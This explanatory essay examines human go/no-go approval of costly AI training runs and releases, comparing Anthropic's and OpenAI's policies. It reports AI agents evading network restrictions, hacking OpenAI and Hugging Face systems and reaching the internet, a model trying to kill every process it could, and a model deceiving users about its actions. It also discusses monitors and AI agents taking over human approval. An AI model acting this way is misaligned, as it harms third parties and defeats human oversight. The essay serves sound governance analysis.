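# Human approval of costly AI training runs and model releases: what it can and cannot catch

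## What is an approval gate, and where in a model's life does it stand?

An approval gate is a point in a project where work may not continue until an authorised person approves. The choice to proceed or not is called a go/no-go decision. In AI development, two gates get most of the attention. One comes before an expensive training run, when a developer is about to commit a great deal of computing power to creating or changing a model. The other comes before the model is released to people outside the company.

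Approval gates matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a few companies can afford to build. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it paused training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. No published study appears to compare developers that use approval gates with those that do not. Judgements about the gates therefore rest on indirect evidence from developers' past decisions, the record of sign-off in other industries, and experiments on human reviewers.

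### One model's life, stage by stage

Before training a new model at full size, researchers train small versions to test a data mix or a training method, then extrapolate from the results. This takes staff time and a small fraction of the company's chips. The small models can do little, and anyone can delete a failed one. They matter to an approval gate mostly as evidence about the full run. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices issued before the first AI Safety Summit, suggested that developers give authorities evidence from small models that the full run would not pose unacceptable risk.

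Pre-training comes next. The model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection, using thousands of chips for weeks or months. This produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. The new danger at this stage is therefore theft or leakage, and the UK government warned that merely possessing some models may be dangerous if the developer cannot secure them. A developer that stops training half-way loses money and time, but it cannot undo the theft of a copy.

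Reinforcement learning (RL) runs come next, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a security flaw, and receives a reward for success. Many of these tasks require it to run code and use tools, so it now acts on other computers. It does this while still in development, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that such models may not yet have completed the safety and alignment training that teaches them to behave as their developer intends.

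*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for naming the people who control AI development, reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 September, another model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A developer can stop an RL run and go back to a saved earlier version of the model, losing the work done since, but this doesn't undo what the model did to other people's servers.

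In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Spending shifts from making the model to running it, and the model gets wider access. According to IT之家, OpenAI's employees can at this stage give a model access to resources such as the broader internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. In one mundane mishap reported by IT Brief UK, an OpenAI model found some stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in that computing environment, but the command timed out and never ran. Staff can quickly withdraw a model from internal use and may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't take back a secret the model has already sent outside.

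External release opens the model to outsiders, some of whom will want to misuse it. How much the developer can undo depends on how it gives them access. If they use the model through a product or a programming interface, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and it can restrict access or shut the service down. OpenAI chose this route for GPT-6 Astra, and planned to limit advanced security work at first to a small group of testers. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If a developer publishes the weights instead, nobody can recall them, as the UK government noted, and users may be able to remove the safeguards.

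After release, developers continue to retrain a model, attach new tools to it and adjust its filters. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. An update can thus add a dangerous ability for very little money. If the developer hosts the model, it can roll back the update but cannot undo what people have already done with it.

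Gates stand before the steps in this sequence that cannot be reversed, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, control over such a step exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand. The large training run is the last point before a more capable model exists that could be stolen or could act, and release is the last point before outsiders have it. OpenAI divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and now requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next, which adds a checkpoint before internal use. A gate can also stand partway through a run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

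One objection to putting so much weight on two points is that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who describe it this way, write that earlier decisions (which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run, which incidents to class as minor) may have made the release inevitable. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat the release gate as sufficient. It is a weaker reason not to have one, since the approver can ask to see those earlier choices.

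### What makes a run "high-cost"

The most common measure is computing power, counted in arithmetic operations. For pre-training, engineers use a rule of thumb: total operations are roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

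6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would need about 87 days. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $83 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and electricity for anything else. The formula fits RL runs poorly because much of their computing goes to letting the model attempt tasks. Monitoring those attempts takes more computing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

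Operations are a useful trigger for approval because a developer can estimate them before the run begins, and some laws use them for that reason. The price of a single run is harder to determine because developers seldom publish it. The best recent indication of scale is a much broader figure, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, from the news outlet The Information. It estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum consists of commitments stretching years ahead, so it is not the price of a training run, but it gives an idea of the spending behind each go/no-go decision.

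The third kind of cost is the chips and staff time that the run ties up. Reserved chips bring in no revenue while idle, and engineers rebuilding a test environment are not doing research. When OpenAI tightened its security rules after the Hugging Face incident, a significant number of its workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to upgraded environments, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

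Cost is only a rough guide to danger. A short, cheap RL run on an already powerful model may add more risk than an expensive run on a weak one. OpenAI's monitoring rules use ability instead, covering all RL training with tools for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A sensible trigger for approval probably needs to include both cost and ability.

### The six parts of a gate

A procedure counts as an approval gate, in the sense used here, if it has all of the following.

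- A trigger, meaning the event that brings a project to the gate. It might be a planned run above a set number of operations, a model that crosses a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance), or a release that gives the model new powers.
- An evidence package: the test results, reports and arguments in front of the approver. At OpenAI this has included a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections, both of which OpenAI introduced or renamed in 2025. The fullest form is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.
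- A named approver, who takes the decision and answers for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a person here, and rule out a committee or a job title.
- Criteria, written before the results come in. The UK government recommended observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met a threshold. It also conceded that tests fixed in advance are unlikely to detect every risk reliably, so some judgement remains.
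- The power to refuse. Until the approver says yes, the run does not start and the model does not ship. Silence counts as a no.
- A record of the decision and of any override, meaning a decision to proceed against a refusal or an adverse recommendation. Rosenbacke and colleagues want this written before anyone acts on the decision, with the name of whoever overrode a warning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a useful element: the written justification for accepting a risk includes the foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold.

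In an invented example, a company called Tarn wants to sell access to its new model, Tarn 4, with a feature that lets the model run code on customers' machines. Tarn's rules require approval for any release that gives outsiders a new tool, so the feature is the trigger. The product team sends the evidence package to Joan Pryce, the named approver. The package contains capability tests, a report on safeguards, a list of incidents from four months of internal use, and two pages from an engineer who thinks the tests were too easy.

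Tarn fixed its criteria in the spring. The model must refuse at least 95% of a standard set of harmful hacking requests, no serious incident may remain unexplained, and staff must be able to cut off any account within half an hour. Tarn 4 refuses only 91%, so Pryce rejects Thursday's launch. Three weeks later the team returns with a retrained model that refuses 96% and a plan to offer the code feature to forty customers first. She approves, but the approval lapses if anyone finds a general way around the refusals. The record includes both decisions, the evidence, the engineer's objection and Pryce's reply. Tarn's rules allow the chief executive to launch anyway if he does so in writing. If he had done that on Thursday, the record would also include his name and reasons.

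The public rarely sees all six parts of a real decision. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The large run restarted on 28 August with those requirements in place. This decision had evidence, criteria of some kind, and a refusal that took effect, but OpenAI announced the restart without naming who approved it.

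### Advice, audits, monitoring and permission prompts

Advice from a committee is the easiest of these to mistake for a gate, because the committee often does most of the reviewing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and may recommend approving a deployment or strengthening the protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Leadership therefore makes the go/no-go decision. It can release a model over the advisers' objection, and that objection is lost unless someone recorded it.

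An audit examines a decision or a system and reports on it, usually afterwards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, the evaluator METR, is to assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run. Another, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These audits could supply excellent material for an evidence package, but they become part of a gate only if the run or release has to wait for the findings and somebody can refuse approval because of them.

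Continuous monitoring lets activity go on until somebody stops it, whereas a gate blocks it until somebody permits it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that sends frontier RL activity to an AI reviewer at the end of each of the agent's turns and passes suspicious cases to an investigating agent. During the September breach, the system raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An approval given before the run could not have reacted to the breach, but the model was already on the internet when the monitoring alert came.

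In practice, approval and monitoring depend on each other. An approver can require working monitors before a run starts, and the monitors' findings can reopen the decision later. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that warning flags raised during RL inform decisions about whether to continue or modify training. Stop authority, the power to halt something already under way, matters both before and after approval.

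Permission prompts are dialogue boxes in which an AI agent asks its user to allow a single action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. OpenAI says that if its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. The user decides on one step of one task, often in seconds, with no evidence package and no criteria beyond their own sense of what looks reasonable. Even many such approvals do not settle whether the company should have released the model.

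## Why require a named person to sign?

A developer could run an approval gate without naming an approver. A committee could vote, or software could compare test results with a threshold and block any run that failed. Supporters of a named approver make four main arguments, some of which are better arguments for having any kind of gate than for naming the approver.

### Some mistakes cannot be undone

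A company that wrongly holds back a safe model can release it next month, but it can't recall published weights. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, because the company keeps both choices open while it learns more. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the same point about the law, arguing that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, which nobody can do for a catastrophe.

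Waiting only helps if the company learns or fixes something in the meantime. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding problems with its behavior. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more RL, so the refusal left much of the underlying work intact.

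None of this requires a person, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite quarantine, under which ships waited outside the harbour for forty days because checking was slower than sailing. A calendar was enough to determine when the wait ended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI has proposed pausing a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. A person becomes useful when the evidence is mixed, for instance when a model has passed every test but staff still can't explain an incident from the week before.

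### Responsibility in a committee

When a committee of eight makes a decision, each member can assume that one of the others has looked into a worrying result. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on the decision to prevent responsibility from being spread across the group in this way. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) borrow a similar role from older industries, the "risk owner", who is personally responsible for managing a particular risk. They would keep the managers who make risk decisions separate from the executive who advises and challenges them. Without that challenge, they argue, managers are likely to put deadlines and performance targets first.

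How much a signature achieves depends on what can happen to the person who signs. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to consequences, such as a correction, a change in how the company works or, where warranted, a sanction. They consider the name merely decorative where the record can change nothing. Suppose Joan Pryce, the approver at the invented company Tarn, releases a model over an engineer's objection and it damages customers' machines. She is answerable if she must explain herself to the board. She is also accountable if the board can then remove her as approver or rewrite the release rules.

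凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants to hold the senior managers in charge of a training run accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and to count both in their performance reviews. The effect of those performance reviews will depend on how much weight they give to safety compared with speed. OpenAI also wants several senior people, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and would let any one of them veto the run. A veto is better than a committee vote because a majority can't override one reviewer's refusal, but each reviewer may still rely on the others.

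Personal consequences can also make approvers worse at their job. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. An approver who expects to lose her job over any incident can protect herself by refusing everything slightly unusual. They propose judging her by how she decided instead of how things turned out, based on whether the team disclosed the evidence and stated its uncertainty, and whether she answered the warning in writing. That seems the right standard, though it will be hard to apply after a disaster, when everyone knows which warning mattered.

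These arguments rest mostly on theory and analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, and concede that the theories they cite don't establish that their proposals will work. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Evidence and objections before the decision

A person about to sign has a reason to ask for missing evidence, which gives staff a reason to gather it early. This is probably the most practical benefit of a signature, and a company can get it even if the approver never refuses anything. One way to measure whether a gate is useful is therefore to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider more informative than the number of stops.

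They want the challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on approval. They also warn about companies that log a genuine objection too late to change the decision.

Campos and colleagues argue that developers can do most of their risk work before the final training run begins. They can work out how a model might cause harm, decide how much risk is acceptable, and write rules linking the model's abilities to the protections it needs. For example, a rule might require a stated level of security for the weights if the model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. During training, developers would then take the measurements and run an open-ended search for surprises. The approver can compare the results with a rule that staff wrote before they had a launch date to meet.

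Staff can still assemble a persuasive file from poor evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is challenging to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Campos and colleagues write that managers at each level have an incentive to pass good news upwards, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs. Requiring a senior manager to sign does nothing about this unless the signer can talk to the people who ran the tests.

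### Keeping the largest decisions with people

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the evaluator Apollo Research, describes how AI developers are passing their research work to AI agents. The agents already write most of the code at some companies, and do a growing share of the review. People still decide whether to start a costly pre-training run or deploy a model, but Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon delegate these decisions too.

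Part of their reasoning is arithmetic, known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, including five for human approval. If AI agents do the other 95 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 14.5 days, and approval accounts for about a third of it. Approval is then the obvious step to cut, even though it takes no longer than before.

Removing the human approver would be dangerous if the agents had goals their developer did not intend. An agent that could approve decisions could let another agent into the company's systems with too few safeguards, or steer research towards models that are harder for people to monitor. Pistillo and colleagues also think that reviewers would find it harder to spot bad intentions in a high-level decision than in a narrow task. Requiring human approval stops agents from approving these steps themselves, provided that the computing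 systems enforce the requirement. It helps less if agents designed the tests, ran them and summarised the results, because they will already have shaped most of what the approver sees.

A human committee could also keep the decision away from AI agents, so this argument supports requiring a single named signer only when combined with the earlier point about diffused responsibility. People also need enough time to decide. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Such a wait would give a human approver time to read the evidence without being the only one holding up the next model.

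### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger of putting a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system may similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

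An AI developer could easily create a moral crumple zone by accident. An approver might receive 200 pages the evening before a launch that the chief executive has already announced, and sign. If the model then causes harm, the company can dismiss her and say it has dealt with the problem, while the people who set the date keep their jobs. Without a named approver, the company would at least have to explain the harm some other way.

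The best reply is to give the approver the powers that the signature implies, including access to the evidence, time to read it and a refusal that counts. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that naming one person should not make that person responsible for the failure of a whole institution. If Tarn's chief executive launches over Pryce's refusal, a record of the override helps show that he made the decision and is responsible for it. The objection still holds if the approver signs without these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues also accept that not every failure will trace back to one decision or one person.

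### The cost in time

Signing takes seconds, but reading the evidence takes longer, and a refusal can hold up a project for weeks. OpenAI says that its strengthened requirements slow its releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues list surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges as people who sign for their decisions, and claim that none of them is slower for it, which can't be quite right.

Most of the cost probably comes from refusals. In the invented training run described earlier, leaving 20,000 chips idle for six weeks at two dollars per chip-hour would cost about $40 million, before counting staff time or lost sales. A review by a few dozen specialists costs much less. Developers can reduce the delay by preparing evidence early, as Campos and colleagues recommend, and by keeping formal approval for a few large or irreversible steps. Requiring a signature for every small experiment would waste time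 and teach people to sign without reading.

### Stopping while rivals continue

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Developers seem to have worried about this. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic removed a promise to pause development from its safety policy in February 2026. In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

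Three months later Anthropic delayed pre-training one of its own models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

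Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Business Times notes that the shares were rebounding from a slide the week before, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. The two companies' decisions show that a developer can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals, but they are poor evidence about a six-month pause.

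Developers would lose less by stopping if they had an agreement with each other. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI says its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed, as many treaties do. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi proposed a less formal arrangement where Anthropic, which then had the stronger model, could hold back its next large model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

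Competition gives companies less reason to object to naming an approver than to letting her refuse. A company can publish who approves its training runs without slowing them down or disclosing anything about its models. But if competition means the approver can never refuse, publishing her name will achieve very little.

### How often would a gate stop a flawed project?

Some rough numbers help in weighing these benefits and costs. The formula below is an original illustration, and all its values are invented. Suppose that a project has a serious flaw. The gate stops it only if four things happen, each with a probability that assumes the steps before it went well:

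- v is the chance that the flaw is visible in the evidence, meaning that a competent reader could recognise it from the tests and reports.
- d is the chance that this evidence reaches the approver intact.
- r is the chance that the approver refuses.
- h is the chance that the refusal holds, with nobody overriding it or finding a way around it.

The chance of stopping the flawed project, s, is the product of the four:

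s = v × d × r × h = 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30.

Each step works more often than it fails, yet the gate lets through seven flawed projects in ten.

Since d, r and h can't exceed 1, s can't exceed v. If the approver refuses every project in which she sees a flaw, r becomes 1 and s rises to 0.43. If the evidence also always arrives intact and nobody ever overrides her, s reaches its limit of 0.6. If tests reveal only one serious flaw in ten, even the firmest approver would stop at most a tenth of the flawed projects. She might block a few more by refusing projects at random, but the team wouldn't know what to fix and would probably come back with the flaw still there.

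OpenAI faced this difficulty in 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An approver in June could have received every log file and still seen only an oddity. Her v would have been low, and courage could not have raised it.

### What is the gate worth?

To put a value on the gate, let p be the chance that a project is seriously flawed and L the loss if a flawed project goes ahead. D is the cost of a delay, f is the chance that the approver wrongly stops a sound project, and C is the cost of the review. Then:

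net value = p·s·(L − D) − (1 − p)·f·D − C.

The formula adds up the losses that the gate prevents, less the delay needed to fix the flaw. It then subtracts the cost of delaying sound projects and the cost of the review. Take p = 0.05, L = $10 billion, D = $200 million, f = 0.1 and C = $5 million:

- Losses prevented: 0.05 × 0.3024 × $9.8 billion ≈ $148 million.
- Needless delays: 0.95 × 0.1 × $200 million = $19 million.
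- Review: $5 million.

The gate is worth about $124 million per project. The needless delays cost almost four times as much as the review. The next table varies only p and L.

| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$22 million | $5 million | $277 million |
| 5% | −$12 million | $124 million | $1.5 billion |
| 20% | $27 million | $572 million | $6.0 billion |

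If the potential loss is $10 billion, the gate pays for itself when more than about 0.8% of projects are flawed. If 5% of projects are flawed, it pays for itself when the potential loss exceeds roughly $1.8 billion. Gates therefore make the most sense for powerful models and little sense for minor ones.

Competition can change whether the gate is worth having. If falling behind rivals raises the cost of a delay to $2 billion, the gate in the main example loses about $74 million per project. The gate also prevents less harm if a rival is going to release an equally dangerous model anyway.

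The answer also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the developer would bear only $1 billion of a $10 billion loss and outsiders the rest. The gate is still worth $124 million to everyone combined, but it costs the developer $12 million. This is plausible because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, as Common Dreams points out. A company that looked only at its own accounts might reasonably decide against a gate that the public would want, which is a reason for someone outside the company to require one.

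### Where these numbers mislead

There is no agreed price for a catastrophe. A large enough L makes the formula justify almost any gate, however poor, so the result depends more on the chosen price than on the gate. For harms that are hard to quantify, Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harmful event and capping its probability instead. In the main example, 5% of projects are flawed and the gate misses 70% of those, so 3.5% of all projects are flawed and go ahead. The gate is worth $124 million but would fail a 1% limit. To meet that limit, it would have to stop 80% of flawed projects, which is impossible while the tests reveal only 60% of flaws, so the company would have to build safer models or better tests.

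The four factors also tend to rise and fall together. Suppose half of all projects are calm, with d, r and h at 0.95, 0.9 and 1, and half are rushed, with 0.65, 0.5 and 0.8. The averages match the original figures, but the gate stops 51% of flawed calm projects and only 16% of flawed rushed ones. Rushed teams probably make more mistakes as well. If 8% of rushed projects and 2% of calm ones are flawed, the average is still 5%, but the value of the gate drops from $124 million to about $87 million.

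## Who has to approve training runs and releases today?

AI developers still decide for themselves who must approve a training run or a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer approve. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate does. California and the European Union require the largest developers to publish their procedures and follow them, but neither requires a named person to sign before training starts.

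The choice of approver affects how much of the evidence gets through, how free the approver is to refuse, and whether a refusal holds.

### Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, bases the decision on a Risk Report, which covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they behave, what protections are in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal specialists draft the report, and colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

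The two executives tell the board of directors afterwards, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument, which is the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers other developers' models already create. The extra approval makes sense because executives who want to move quickly can usually point to a more reckless competitor. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the two executives do, they also decide whether the board and the Trust have to approve the report.

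Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, either. The natural reading is that both must approve, so either can refuse.

The officer also interprets the policy, oversees its implementation, receives reports of breaches and proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive. Changes need the approval of the board, which must consult the Trust first. Staff can instead report a breach to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and any complaint about the officer goes to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

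Anthropic (2026) published examples of lapses that a check on procedure can find. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal in both cases. The second lapse seems more serious, since weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is.

### When Anthropic's approval applies

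Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report describes its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. For example, a report published on 1 June could cover the models in use on 2 May but omit one that staff started using on 5 May, even if that model turned out to be much better at automating research. Once Anthropic determines that the new model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis. The model may have been in use for weeks by then. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision still appears reasonable.

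Between reports, the company relies on the officer's general duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". The officer can therefore approve a training run in advance, but the policy does not define when a run becomes relevant and sets no cost or amount of computing at which a team must ask. The 2024 version at least had measurable triggers for a new round of testing, either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The current version uses the calendar and Anthropic's judgement of how capable a model is.

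Anthropic must commission a full external review in only two cases. The first is when the Trust asks for one. The second is when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the gain would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9).

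The external review may come too late to inform the original decision. Anthropic gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If the two executives approved and circulated a report on 1 March, the comments might appear on 7 April. The comments could still persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model, but the executives would have made their decision without them. Anthropic says it will try to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

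### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* separates the people who assess the evidence from the person who decides. Staff first run automated tests and compare the results with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can accept that the model is below that level, treat the model as having reached it, or ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model.

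If the model is above the threshold, the group also examines a Safeguards Report. It can then recommend deployment, more tests of the protections, stronger protections, or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That aim is reasonable when a small fix is enough, but it may make the group reluctant to recommend a long delay.

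OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any question the group can't. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. This is useful in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could make things worse. But the policy as written would also let leadership release a model before receiving the group's advice.

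OpenAI's board has more power on paper than Anthropic's. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the committee doesn't have to see every decision before it takes effect, and reversing a release is much harder than refusing one.

The framework mainly governs deployment. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art (even if only staff will use it), and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A release doesn't need a new assessment if an existing Safeguards Report deals with its risks. The advisory group decides ambiguous cases.

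OpenAI's framework covers training when the company expects severe risk during development, and OpenAI then selects a checkpoint to assess. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, while those with "Critical" capability also need them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement framework before or since, although it has described separate safety reviews between stages of development.

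Outsiders often can't tell who holds the relevant posts. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months. A former employee told the newsletter that even inside the company, they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". That is one person's account from more than a year ago, but it suggests staff may need to know the approver's name as much as the public does.

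| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence? | Internal specialists | The framework assigns no particular team |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates |
| Who else can block or overrule? | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, which may reverse a decision |
| Does the policy name a person? | No, only job titles | No, only a job title, with delegation allowed |
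| Start of training | Officer may have to approve, but there is no fixed trigger | Mainly models likely to pose severe risks during development |
| Internal deployment | Yes, but published analysis may come later | Agents that substantially advance the state of the art |
| External release | Yes | Yes, unless an existing report covers the risks |

Neither company meets the standard set by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a person's name on each decision. Anthropic comes closer because its chief executive is publicly known and its policy doesn't let him delegate the decision. To identify who decided at OpenAI, an outsider would first have to know whether the chief executive had delegated the decision.

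### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its work went to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

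OpenAI denied disbanding the team. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin notes that nobody disputes this division of work by subject, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether these people still make up a team.

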